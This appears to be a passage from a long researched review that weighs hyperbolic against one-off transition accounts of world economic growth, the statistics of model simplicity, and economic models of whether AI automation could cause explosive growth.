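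The only acceleration in that model is the shift itself. The model is a precise version of the one-off transition hypothesis, and it shows that growth can rise by a large amount without any feedback from population to ideas.

Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory" (2000) does include this feedback. A growing population slowly speeds up technological change until education becomes valuable enough for parents to have fewer children and teach them more. Better-educated people then improve technology even faster. Growth rises sharply for a time, but the fall in birth rates eventually ends the population boom. The theory therefore has a long, gradual build-up like Kremer's and a distinct transition like Hansen and Prescott's, followed by steady growth.

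Charles Jones combined the two pictures in 2001, in a model that Roodman considers the most thorough attempt to match such a theory to historical data. In the model, which starts in 25,000 BCE, technology and birth rates both respond to the economy. By the 20th century, people in the simulation produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and help from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from better property rights, which let inventors keep more of the value of their work.

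Even in Jones's model, which is built around the feedback loop between population and ideas, a change in institutions contributes more to the acceleration in growth than rising population does. Roodman suggests that larger societies may also develop better institutions. But property rights are an input to Jones's model, so it can't be used to show that another improvement of that size is coming.

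These theories make Kremer's loop weaker evidence for the hyperbolic hypothesis, because the loop can also operate in a history with one major transition. Davidson thinks increasing returns probably played an important part in long-run growth, but that important structural changes also happened around the Industrial Revolution. That seems the most reasonable reading, since each kind of theory explains something the other leaves out.

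### Why the acceleration stopped

The Slate Star Codex essay *1960* plots how long the world economy took to double at different times. Until about 1960, the doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but then they stopped falling.

Kremer's theory offers an explanation for the break. Technology improves faster as the population grows, but people can multiply only so fast. If land's share of income is one third, even population growth of 2.1% a year, the peak reached in the 1960s, offsets only a 0.7% annual improvement in technology. Any improvement beyond that makes people richer.

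As people get richer, they eventually have fewer children. Kremer mentions several possible reasons, including the higher value of parents' time, better opportunities for women and more education. After this fall in birth rates, called the demographic transition, more output no longer leads to more people. In his model, the acceleration ends because it makes people rich enough for birth rates to fall.

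The dates fit reasonably well. Davidson puts the start of the demographic transition in developed countries at about 1880, and growth in income per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900. The transition came later for the world as a whole, where women had almost five children on average in the early 1950s and fewer than two and a half by the late 2010s, according to UN figures cited by Roodman. Rapid population growth in poorer countries and economic catch-up elsewhere kept world output accelerating until the 1960s.

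Slower population growth accounts for much of the later slowdown. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, GWP growth fell by 1.4 percentage points and population growth by about one point. Income per person therefore grew almost as fast in the 2010s as in the 1960s, but the hyperbolic trend would have required it to grow faster.

However, Kremer published his explanation when the slowdown was already visible, so he gets less credit for it than he would for a forecast. The one-off transition hypothesis also explains why growth levelled off. The advantage of Kremer's account is that it explains both the acceleration and its end by the same mechanism, and that birth rates have in fact fallen.

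Growth since the Second World War makes it more likely that the loop behind the earlier acceleration depended on people, and that losing them matters. The alternative is that ideas led to more ideas strongly enough for technology to speed up whatever happened to the population. Kremer shows that this would also make population growth proportional to population if b were 0 and c were about 4. But technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, and with c at 4 this would have made it grow eight times as fast. Its growth did not speed up by anything close to that.

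### Growth when the number of researchers slows

Jones's theory of modern growth follows from the same equation for technology. With b at 1, the growth rate of technology is a · P/A^(1−c), where P now stands for the number of researchers. If c is below 1, this rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. So in the long run

growth rate of technology = growth rate of researchers/(1 − c)

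Economists call such theories semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model usually takes as given.

With c at −2.1, technology grows about a third as fast as the number of researchers. The theory therefore explains how growth could be steady for most of a century while research effort rose enormously, because the number of researchers grew at a fairly constant rate, just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson thinks this kind of theory is about 75% likely to be the right explanation for the recent period.

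Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person averaged a steady 1.7%. If population growth determined income growth, income growth should have slowed too. Jones's theory can accommodate this, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time if a rising share of people go into research, and because American firms also use ideas from other countries. But the share of people doing research can't rise forever, so if its rise has kept income growth steady, recent growth has been faster than the theory allows in the long run.

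The forecast is therefore slower growth. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year and the number of researchers stops growing. With c = −2.1, the growth rate falls to 0.5% after about 32 years and to 0.25% after about 97. The growth time, 1/g, increases by 3.1 years each year, whereas in hyperbolic growth with B = 1 it decreases by one year each year.

The number of researchers is unlikely to stop growing that suddenly, because poorer countries could train many more and rich countries could hire more. But because population growth is slowing, Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible. Growth would speed up again only if something that output can buy, such as AI, did the work that extra people used to do.

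### How much support theory provides

Theory makes the past acceleration easier to believe. Ideas are non-rival, larger isolated societies seem to have developed faster, and a population limited by its food supply would have grown as technology improved. If these claims are right, the broad hyperbolic hypothesis is more likely than the ancient data alone suggest. They support the strict version less, because B equals 1 only for particular combinations of b, c and land's share.

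The same theory weakens the case for the extrapolated dates of 2047 and 2080. Both come from extending a growth curve that depended on higher output leading to a larger population, and that link has largely disappeared. A forecaster who accepts the theory shouldn't use either date as a default for a world in which people still do the research.

Theory also makes it harder to be confident that growth will stay at about 3%. Davidson found that the models he thought most plausible predicted slower growth this century, and that none gave a convincing reason for growth to stay exponential. He therefore considers it more likely that the steady growth since 1900 is temporary, but it could be a pause in a long acceleration or the start of a long decline. That depends on whether the feedback loop behind past acceleration can work without population growth. The historical record can't settle this,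 because until about 1880 the loop had always depended on population growth.

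## How much should simplicity count when the data do not decide?

Simplicity gives the hyperbolic hypothesis a modest advantage as a description of the past, but little advantage as a forecast.

Better data may not settle the question soon. *When Did Growth Begin?*, the study of English productivity described earlier, finds no growth before about 1600, but its range of plausible values includes the very slow growth that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. So one of the most detailed records fits both stagnation and slow hyperbolic growth. When the data can't separate two hypotheses, the conclusion depends mostly on how plausible each one seemed beforehand, which statisticians call its prior probability.

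Shah (2020) considered this problem in *How to make explanations of neurons compositional*, an issue of his Alignment Newsletter, after reading Garfinkel's essay. He thought that the hyperbolic and one-off transition hypotheses both allow growth to accelerate again, but that the hyperbolic one predicts it more strongly. He also found it plausible that the hyperbolic hypothesis should remain the more probable one, because it has theoretical support and is relatively simple. He thought Garfinkel had shown that the evidence for it was weaker than people believed, but had not shown it to be false. Shah was tentative and said he wasn't sure how far to change his mind.

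### Why simpler models start ahead

A model with adjustable parameters allows a range of histories, one for each setting of its parameters, and divides its probability among them. Each extra parameter adds possible histories, so each history gets a smaller share. If a simple model and a complicated one can both match what happened, the simple one usually gave that history a higher probability in advance.

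*A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026), for example, fits two growth rates and a date of change to the prehistoric population of northern South America. The best estimate is that growth rose from 0.8% to 11% a century about 3,600 years ago, and the 95% range for the date is about 480 years wide. If every date in the last 12,900 years had seemed equally likely beforehand, the model would have put about 96% of its probability on dates outside that range. A rival model that implied the right date from the start would have put much less probability there.

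The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a standard approximation to this penalty:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. Lower scores are better. Converting the score back into a probability gives L divided by √n once for each parameter. The factor is √n because n observations typically narrow a parameter to about 1/√n of the range that one observation would leave.

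With 30 observations, each extra parameter divides a model's odds by about 5.5, so two divide them by 30. Kremer's series has 37 intervals and Roodman's has 35, so 30 is a realistic number. If two models seemed equally plausible at first and fit equally well, the one with two more parameters would have a probability of about 3%. For the two to be equally probable, the more complex model would have to make the observed history 30 times as probable as the simpler one does.

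### Christiano's case for continuous acceleration

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano uses this reasoning against the view that economic history consists of three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. He argues that even if three exponentials were in general as likely as continuous acceleration, any particular set of three would be less likely than any particular accelerating curve, because there are more sets to choose from. He also sees no reason to think two sudden jumps were more likely in advance than a continuous but random rise.

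Christiano also argues that people take the idea of three exponentials seriously only because of a folk belief that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sharp breaks. Garfinkel dismisses ancient population figures as guesswork, and Christiano replies that Garfinkel can't then rely on folklore of the same quality to decide which hypotheses deserve attention.

The size of the penalty depends on which models are compared. The parameter count below is illustrative and does not come from any of these papers. It treats the first observation as given and includes one parameter in every model for the size of random shocks.

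| Model | Parameters besides shocks | Total | Cost relative to Roodman's model, with 30 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | s, B and δ | 4 | – |
| One sudden jump | Two growth rates and a date | 4 | None |
| One gradual transition | Two growth rates, a date and a length | 5 | 5.5 |
| Three exponentials with sudden jumps | Three growth rates and two dates | 6 | 30 |
| Roodman's model with a lasting slowdown | s, B, δ, a date and a later growth rate | 6 | 30 |

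Christiano's comparison is with three exponentials, which pay the full factor of 30. Shah's is with a one-off transition, which needs fewer parameters. A single sudden jump costs nothing extra, although it fits the centuries after 1500 badly because growth rose gradually. A gradual transition is the fairer rival, and it costs a factor of 5.5. (One could drop δ from Roodman's model, since it is hard to distinguish from zero. That would multiply the cost of each rival by another 5.5.)

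The last row of the table is a more serious problem for the hyperbolic hypothesis, which also has to explain the slowdown since the 1960s. If the slowdown is bad luck, the model needs no more parameters but requires implausibly large shocks. If the trend ended, the model needs at least two more parameters, an end date and a new growth rate. It then no longer predicts acceleration, and it has as many parameters as three exponentials and at least as many as a gradual one-off transition, both of which already include steady modern growth.

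### Why the penalty is doubtful here

The BIC assumes a large number of independent observations, but the ancient estimates are few and mostly copied or adjusted from each other. Interpolated figures make this worse because, as Roodman warns, they add "spurious information content". If interpolation expanded a series from 30 estimates to 120, the BIC would penalize two extra parameters by a factor of 120 instead of 30, even though the data contained no new information. If the 30 estimates contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, the right factor is about 10.

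Copied data shrink the penalty, but they weaken the evidence for the richer model faster. Suppose two extra parameters make the history 1,000 times as probable when we treat all 30 observations as independent. After the penalty of 30, the richer model leads by about 33 to 1. If the data contain only 10 observations' worth of information, the improvement in fit shrinks to the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. The penalty also falls to 10, so neither model leads. With poor data, the conclusion therefore depends more on the prior, even though the penalty is smaller.

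Applying the same penalty to every parameter is also wrong for models with several eras. Only the figures from the hunting era are informative about growth in that era, and Roodman and Kremer have just three of them. Under the square-root rule, the penalty for that growth rate should therefore be a factor of about 1.7, not 5.5. The penalty for a date can be larger than the standard one. If a jump was equally likely to have come in any of 30 intervals, the penalty for specifying the right one is a factor of 30. Archaeologists and historians can supply rough dates from other evidence, which would reduce the penalty, but using their dates means trusting what Christiano calls folklore.

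A direct comparison of fit would help more than counting parameters. Garfinkel notes that Roodman's paper mostly tests hyperbolic growth against growth that stayed constant throughout history, which is a weak alternative. Christiano guesses that Roodman's model would also fit China's population better than a series of exponentials, despite having fewer parameters.

### Hyperbolas are easy to fit

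Garfinkel has a more basic objection to favoring the hyperbola for its simplicity. When the growth rate of almost anything has recently risen a lot, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably. He suspects that extending such curves usually gives bad forecasts, because the rise more often reflects just a change from one phase to another.

World output provides an example. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world GDP from 1 to 1973 CE, in billions of 1990 dollars:

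GDP = 227,906/(1987 − year)

The curve accounts for 99.56% of the variation in the data. It also puts world GDP at about $38 trillion in 1981, a level the economy reached only around 2000, and makes it infinite in 1987. The close fit provides little information about the ancient economy, because recent values are so much larger that they dominate the calculation. The 1960 population curve was also a hyperbola that fit well and then failed. But the same slowdown caused both failures, so they are weak evidence about hyperbolas in general, and Garfinkel does not survey other cases.

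In the same work, a quadratic hyperbola, which divides by the square of the years remaining, fits GDP better than a simple one. The quadratic form corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate. The simple hyperbola fits population better. Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the data has in effect used a third, which the BIC wouldn't count.

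Choosing to make growth depend on a power of size is a similar decision. Ord calls this a natural and convenient way to get an adjustable equation, but some accelerating equations, such as Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology, never reach infinity. According to Roodman, Kremer's reformulation of Lee's model brought back the possibility of an infinity. A preference for simple accelerating models is therefore not enough to justify an extrapolated date.

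### Concrete stories against parameter counts

Some commenters on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* think that parameter counts matter little. One finds the argument from simplicity only mildly compelling, because what we know about similar systems should easily outweigh a difference in complexity. This commenter can name specific, plausible causes for the great shifts in history, but thinks accounts of continuous growth tend to rely on abstractions such as "knowledge" and "capital". Christiano replies that if there are too many stories about specific shifts, growth starts to look continuous again.

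Garfinkel and Christiano disagree about whether the differences between modern economies and farming economies before the Industrial Revolution make a change of regime more plausible. Garfinkel lists seven differences. For example, in the farming economies most people worked the land, almost all energy came from plants, few people had any education, and organised research hardly existed. He thinks differences this deep make a change of regime believable. Christiano thinks the list makes a jump less likely, because seven causes changing at different times would produce a gradual rise, and a jump would need something to change them all at once.

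Garfinkel replies that we can know the changes came within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that historians often describe them as a chain reaction. He admits that the timing remains partly mysterious. Christiano has the better argument about what to expect in advance, but Garfinkel is right that observed timing can override that expectation. The argument then depends on the historical record rather than on simplicity.

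Christiano accepts one jump on theoretical grounds. If people both find and produce food, and only production is growing, the overall growth rate will rise sharply once farming supplies a large share. He knows of no equally convincing reason for a jump in the last ten thousand years.

The commenters also disagree about what similar systems look like. One thinks most industries grow in a burst, level off and often decline. Christiano sees steady improvement over decades in semiconductors, batteries, construction and farming, and another commenter cites price data showing exponential trends of more than 30 years for some chemicals. Even if Christiano is right, these examples don't favour the hyperbolic hypothesis much, because improvement at a constant percentage rate isn't acceleration.

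The commenter who prefers concrete stories accepts part of the argument about parameters, and puts much more probability on the claim that a few large shifts shaped history than on any particular list of three. A vague claim like this avoids the penalty because it includes many possible histories, but it also predicts less. Christiano points out that adding unspecified revolutions to a model brings it closer to the view that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so soon. Garfinkel agrees, and thinks this much uncertainty may be justified.

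### Three meanings of "simple"

People who call the hyperbolic hypothesis simple may mean that it has few parameters, that it relies on one mechanism, or that it needs no change of regime. It does not do equally well on all three:

| Meaning of "simple" | Which hypothesis does best | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Few parameters | Hyperbolic, up to about 1960 | The advantage disappears if the model has to include a lasting slowdown |
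| One mechanism | Hyperbolic, in Kremer's version | Explaining why the acceleration ended takes a second assumption, about birth rates |
| No change of regime | Hyperbolic up to about 1960, but tied with the one-off transition if the record runs to today | Both need another break if the record goes back a million years |

The mechanisms behind the two accounts are closer in simplicity than they seem. Kremer's link between people and ideas explains why growth accelerated, but explaining why the acceleration ended takes a separate assumption, that birth rates fall once incomes are high enough. Hansen and Prescott's model of a single transition is nearly as simple, since growth rises only because land stops mattering. *When Did Growth Begin?* gives this model some support by attributing much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land rather than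 to faster productivity growth.

The hyperbolic hypothesis has a change of regime at each end of its trend, the first at the emergence of language, which Roodman dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and the second at the slowdown of the 20th century. Between them, its single trend is simpler than the two eras of the one-off transition. But from 10,000 BCE to the present, each hypothesis needs one change, either when the hyperbolic trend stopped or when fast growth began.

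### Are theory and simplicity separate reasons?

Shah gives theory and simplicity as two reasons to favour the hyperbolic hypothesis. They are different reasons if "simple" means having few parameters, but largely the same reason if it means that one mechanism explains everything, because that mechanism is the theory.

Suppose, for example, that simplicity favours the hyperbolic hypothesis by a factor of 5 and theory favours it by a factor of 3. If the two are independent, even starting odds become 15 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If theory adds nothing that simplicity has not already covered, the odds are only 5 to 1, or 83%, and the hypothesis is almost three times as likely to be wrong.

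Kremer designed his model to explain the long acceleration of population growth, so its agreement with that pattern can't count as a successful prediction. But he didn't invent its mechanism, that more people produce more ideas, for that purpose. Roodman points out that the economist Simon Kuznets had already written in 1960 about larger populations producing more geniuses, and that Paul Romer's work on ideas in 1986 and 1990 was about modern economies. This earlier work and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions separately support the mechanism, but they don't show that it was strong enough to make growth accelerate. For that, Kremer relied partly on the pattern he wanted to explain.

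The two reasons are also hard to combine because the simple curve only approximates the theory. Roodman's simulated economy has technology, capital, people and skills, and needs 16 numbers to describe how they affect each other. His statistical model has only four parameters because it replaces all of this with one equation for output. That equation approximates the full system well only when the system is close to exploding or collapsing. The curve is therefore simpler than the full model but less realistic.

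The hyperbolic curve and the theory behind it also have different implications for the present. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043, whereas under the most plausible growth theories it is unsurprising that growth has stopped rising since 1880. Someone who accepts the hyperbolic hypothesis because of the theory therefore has a reason to reject forecasts made by extrapolating the curve.

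Odds of two or three to one for the broad hyperbolic hypothesis over a one-off transition seem reasonable for growth up to the mid-20th century. They are a judgement, not a calculation, but they allow for a small parameter penalty, some independent support from theory, and the historians' case on the other side. Shah's preference is therefore defensible as a view of the past. But the strong prediction of acceleration comes from the version in which the trend never really ended, and theory gives that version little support. Shah (2021), in *What economic growth theory has to say about transformative AI*, puts much less weight on the shape of the past curve, writing only, in a summary of Davidson, that the growth rate rose "maybe continuously, maybe not" until about a century ago.

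## Would AI restart the acceleration, and does that help to date it?

In most growth models that allow for AI capable of nearly all human work, such AI would restart the acceleration. But these models describe what would happen after it arrives, and growth history is a poor guide to when that will be.

### Putting AI in place of people

Growth stopped accelerating after people began to have fewer children as they got richer, because extra output no longer led to more researchers. AI could restore that link. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, a richer economy can build more chips and run more of these systems, and their discoveries make the economy richer still.

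Davidson made the first full case for this in 2021. In his account, AI systems would produce ideas that lead to more AI systems, through better computer designs, more efficient software and greater wealth to spend on computers. AI would have to replace people in a very wide range of the work of finding and applying ideas, including research, starting businesses and upgrading factories. If an essential part of that work still needed people, it could hold back the rest.

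To explain why ordinary machines don't have this effect, he imagines handing out laptops a billion at a time. The first billion make their users more productive, but by the eleventh billion there is hardly anyone left who needs one. If AI systems could use the laptops too, the supply of users would no longer run out.

In Roodman's example, growth accelerates only if c, the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, is above a threshold. With people outside the feedback loop, that threshold is −1.5, and the estimates of c are too low to reach it. If AI takes over the work of people, the threshold falls back to −9, and the same estimates imply acceleration.

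Growth could also become very fast without accelerating indefinitely. Suppose machines, including AI, do all the work, and doubling the machines doubles output. Then

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation

With rough modern values of 20% of output invested, 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, and 5% depreciation, the formula gives 3% growth, no faster than today. To reach 30% with the same rate of investment, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year, so AI workers would need to be cheap as well as capable.

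*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review of the arguments, finds that growth could be explosive even without increasing returns to scale. Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, explains that if AI needed about as much computing as a human brain, the effective workforce would grow at double-digit rates at 2023 computing prices. But nobody knew how much computing such AI would need, or what the robots for physical work would cost.

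### How likely is explosive growth?

Davidson put the probability that AI will cause explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI will arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100 and, if it does, a more than one in three chance that growth will reach that rate. Multiplying the two gives the 10%. He also put the probability that the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years by 2100, which means growth of 1.4% a year, at 25% or more.

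Economists were more sceptical. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson discounts these forecasts somewhat, because few of the experts specialised in long-range forecasting, the survey showed them growth rates only for the 20th century, and nobody asked them about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

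Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even. They find many of the usual objections weak, including the one about physical limits. They estimate that the world could use 1,000 times as much energy as it does now, which would allow about 26 years of 30% annual growth even if energy use rose in proportion to output.

They take regulation more seriously, along with the possibility that automation will take a century or more. They also worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If AI were so unreliable that people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, and doing more of the automated tasks couldn't substitute for that human work, growth might never become explosive.

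### Two models that disagree

In 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, a model of the world economy in which investment in chips and AI research lets AI take over more and more tasks. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of them. They also ran a more cautious version, in which AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers can't switch to other tasks. In that version, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive only around full automation.

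Potlogea and Ho don't treat the model's dates as forecasts. Its default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the amount committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain this gap. Investors may be far too cautious, or they may know of obstacles that the model leaves out.

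Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect a much slower acceleration. In their model, production requires many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever cost less. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is a "weak link", because a limited amount of it keeps output finite even with unlimited amounts of all the others. They set σ at 0.3.

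To measure past automation, they had a ChatGPT research tool list essential tasks in several US industries and judge when machines took them over. By this rough method, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Long-run growth hardly changed in that time. But they calculate that 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Past automation therefore seems to have kept growth going without speeding it up.

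They then project two futures. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In both futures, growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the result depends on Φ, the combined strength of the feedback from ideas, automation and investment. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business.

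The private-business figure is so close to 1 that the choice of σ matters a great deal. Their approximation is

Φ ≈ (growth in people's own productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ))/growth rate of output

For private business this is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 0.98. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changed, the result would be 1.3, and growth would explode.

Even with Φ at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, because the long-run rate is Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, which is assumed to be 1%. If the population stopped growing, as the UN expects it to this century, the same formula would give no long-run growth.

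### If a twentieth of the work stays human

Bottlenecks are the main objection to explosive growth, and Jones and Tonetti have a simple formula for their effect. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at every task except a few essential ones that people still do. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/h)^(σ/(1 − σ))

where h is the share of today's spending that goes to the tasks people keep. The table applies the formula to three values of σ. The last, 0.61, is the one implied by GATE's default settings.

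| Spending on tasks that stay human (h) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 2 times | 5 times | 12 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 7 times | 100 times | 1,200 times |

The first row corresponds to AI taking over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in that third raises output by less than a fifth. If 5% of the work stays human, output rises 3.6-fold and can then grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such work include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

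With GATE's σ, the same 5% allows a 100-fold increase, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two models. There is limited evidence on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour, but that estimate applies to an economy where people still do much of the work.

The formula also assumes that no one moves into the remaining tasks. If those tasks employ 5% of workers today and everyone else joined them, human output there would rise 20-fold, and so would the limit on total output. With σ at 0.3, the limit would be about 72 times today's output instead of 3.6 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit of this second kind for research, with the exponent 1/(1 − σ) in place of σ/(1 − σ). Since not everyone can become an electrician or a nurse, a realistic limit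 for the economy is probably between the two.

Output can grow explosively for a time even if it has an upper limit. At 30% a year, it rises 3.6-fold in just under five years and 72-fold in about 16. But if the 3.6-fold rise took 30 years, growth would average only 4.4% a year. A fixed human share therefore rules out lasting explosive growth, but whether there is an explosive period at all depends on the speed of automation.

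Many who expect explosive growth reply that the human share won't stay fixed. Epoch AI points out that when bottlenecks are severe, automating the last few tasks raises output the most. Cutting the human share from 5% to 1% makes output five times as large in the table when σ is 0.5. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than they assume. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

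This reply is sound if AI can eventually do everything, including physical work and work that customers want a person to do. But Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains. So the bottleneck argument is a better reason to expect delay than to think explosive growth impossible.

### Automating AI research first

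AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, so this research may be automated well before most other work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

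One part of the loop needs no new chips, because better AI software lets the same chips do more research. This part can accelerate by itself only if r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. It adds that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

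Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip designs and 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more chips. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the software loop can stall in two ways. If AI needs less computing power to run but takes over new tasks too slowly, people become the limiting factor. If AI can do more tasks but needs as much computing power for each one, the same total computing power has to cover more work.

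Faster AI progress is also not the same as faster GWP growth. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all production would greatly raise growth even without automated research. Automated research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates how the extent of automation affects growth. It compares an economy with AI agents that can work and replicate by themselves to one in which AI only assists people. From 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. If agents make up at least 90% of research staff, its growth advantage by 2045 is 25 percentage points or more.

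| Model | What explosive growth requires | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GATE (Potlogea and Ho) | Automation of 50–70% of tasks, or nearly all in the cautious version | Growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation of every task, or Φ above 1 with the human share shrinking to zero | 2.5% growth by 2075, or infinite income by about 2060 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Feedback that outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas | Infinite output within six years, if AI fully automates software research |

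### Growth in late 2026

Growth has not accelerated so far. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second (Wiseman 2026, *Consumer spending and AI investment lifted U.S. growth to 2.2%*). World growth is about 3% a year.

In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman put the AI boom's contribution to US growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points (IBTimes UK, *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*). The bank Wells Fargo attributes about a quarter of the past year's growth to AI spending (Marketplace, *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A and I*, 2026), which would be roughly half a point. The forecasting firm Capital Economics estimates 0.3 points for both 2025 and 2026 (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*).

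Estimates for 2025 vary even more. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that economists attributed between none and 92% of that year's US growth to AI investment. Imports are the main difficulty in making these estimates. Furman estimates that about 75% of data centre investment is spent on imported goods, which add to other countries' output.

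None of these figures shows that AI has restored the lost feedback, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it proves useful. The spending is, however, the first half of the loop, in which output funds more AI. CBS News reports that the largest technology companies will spend about $800 billion in 2026, but that is only about a thirtieth of what GATE's default settings called for a year earlier.

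The second half, in which AI raises output, is harder to see. US output per hour has grown by 2.5–3% a year since late 2023, up from 1–2% in the late 2010s (Smith 2026, *Something feels weird about this economy*). But the biggest change was in manufacturing, not office work, and firms were also using their machines and buildings for longer hours.

Most economists expect AI to have a modest effect on growth over the next decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts, 12 of which have AI adding less than three percentage points to annual growth. The lowest, from Acemoglu, is 0.07 points. The two exceptions are GATE, at 30%, and a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI can do everything within 20 years and growth reaches 18%. Erdil, who helped build GATE, doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

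The forecasts differ partly because they assume different kinds of AI. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by the White House's economic advisers, collects estimates that run from about 1% to 45% of extra GDP, and notes that they all assume AI replaces only part of human labour. For AI that can do every human task, it cites a model by Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% a year. A forecast of slow growth may therefore assume that such powerful AI won't exist within the period, rather than that it would have little effect.

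### What follows AI, and when AI comes

If AI restarts the acceleration, growth theory can help to predict what happens after AI arrives, but not when it will arrive. For example, Davidson based his 10% on two numbers, and one of them, the chance that human-level AI arrives in time, came from forecasts of AI itself. Someone who used the 10% as evidence about when AI will arrive would be counting those forecasts twice.

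The dates in the newer models also come from assumptions about AI. GATE relies on trends in computing, and the six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues depend on software research already being automated. Jones and Tonetti come closest to a date based on economic history, because they extend the record of automation since 1950. But their two scenarios differ by many decades, and which is more likely depends on whether AI will make all machines improve as fast as computers have.

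Twelve thousand years of growth data do little to help date transformative AI. If the feedback loop stays broken until something replaces people, growth in the meantime would look much the same whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2130. The extrapolations to 2047 and 2080 don't account for the break, so we can't use them to predict when AI will restore the loop.

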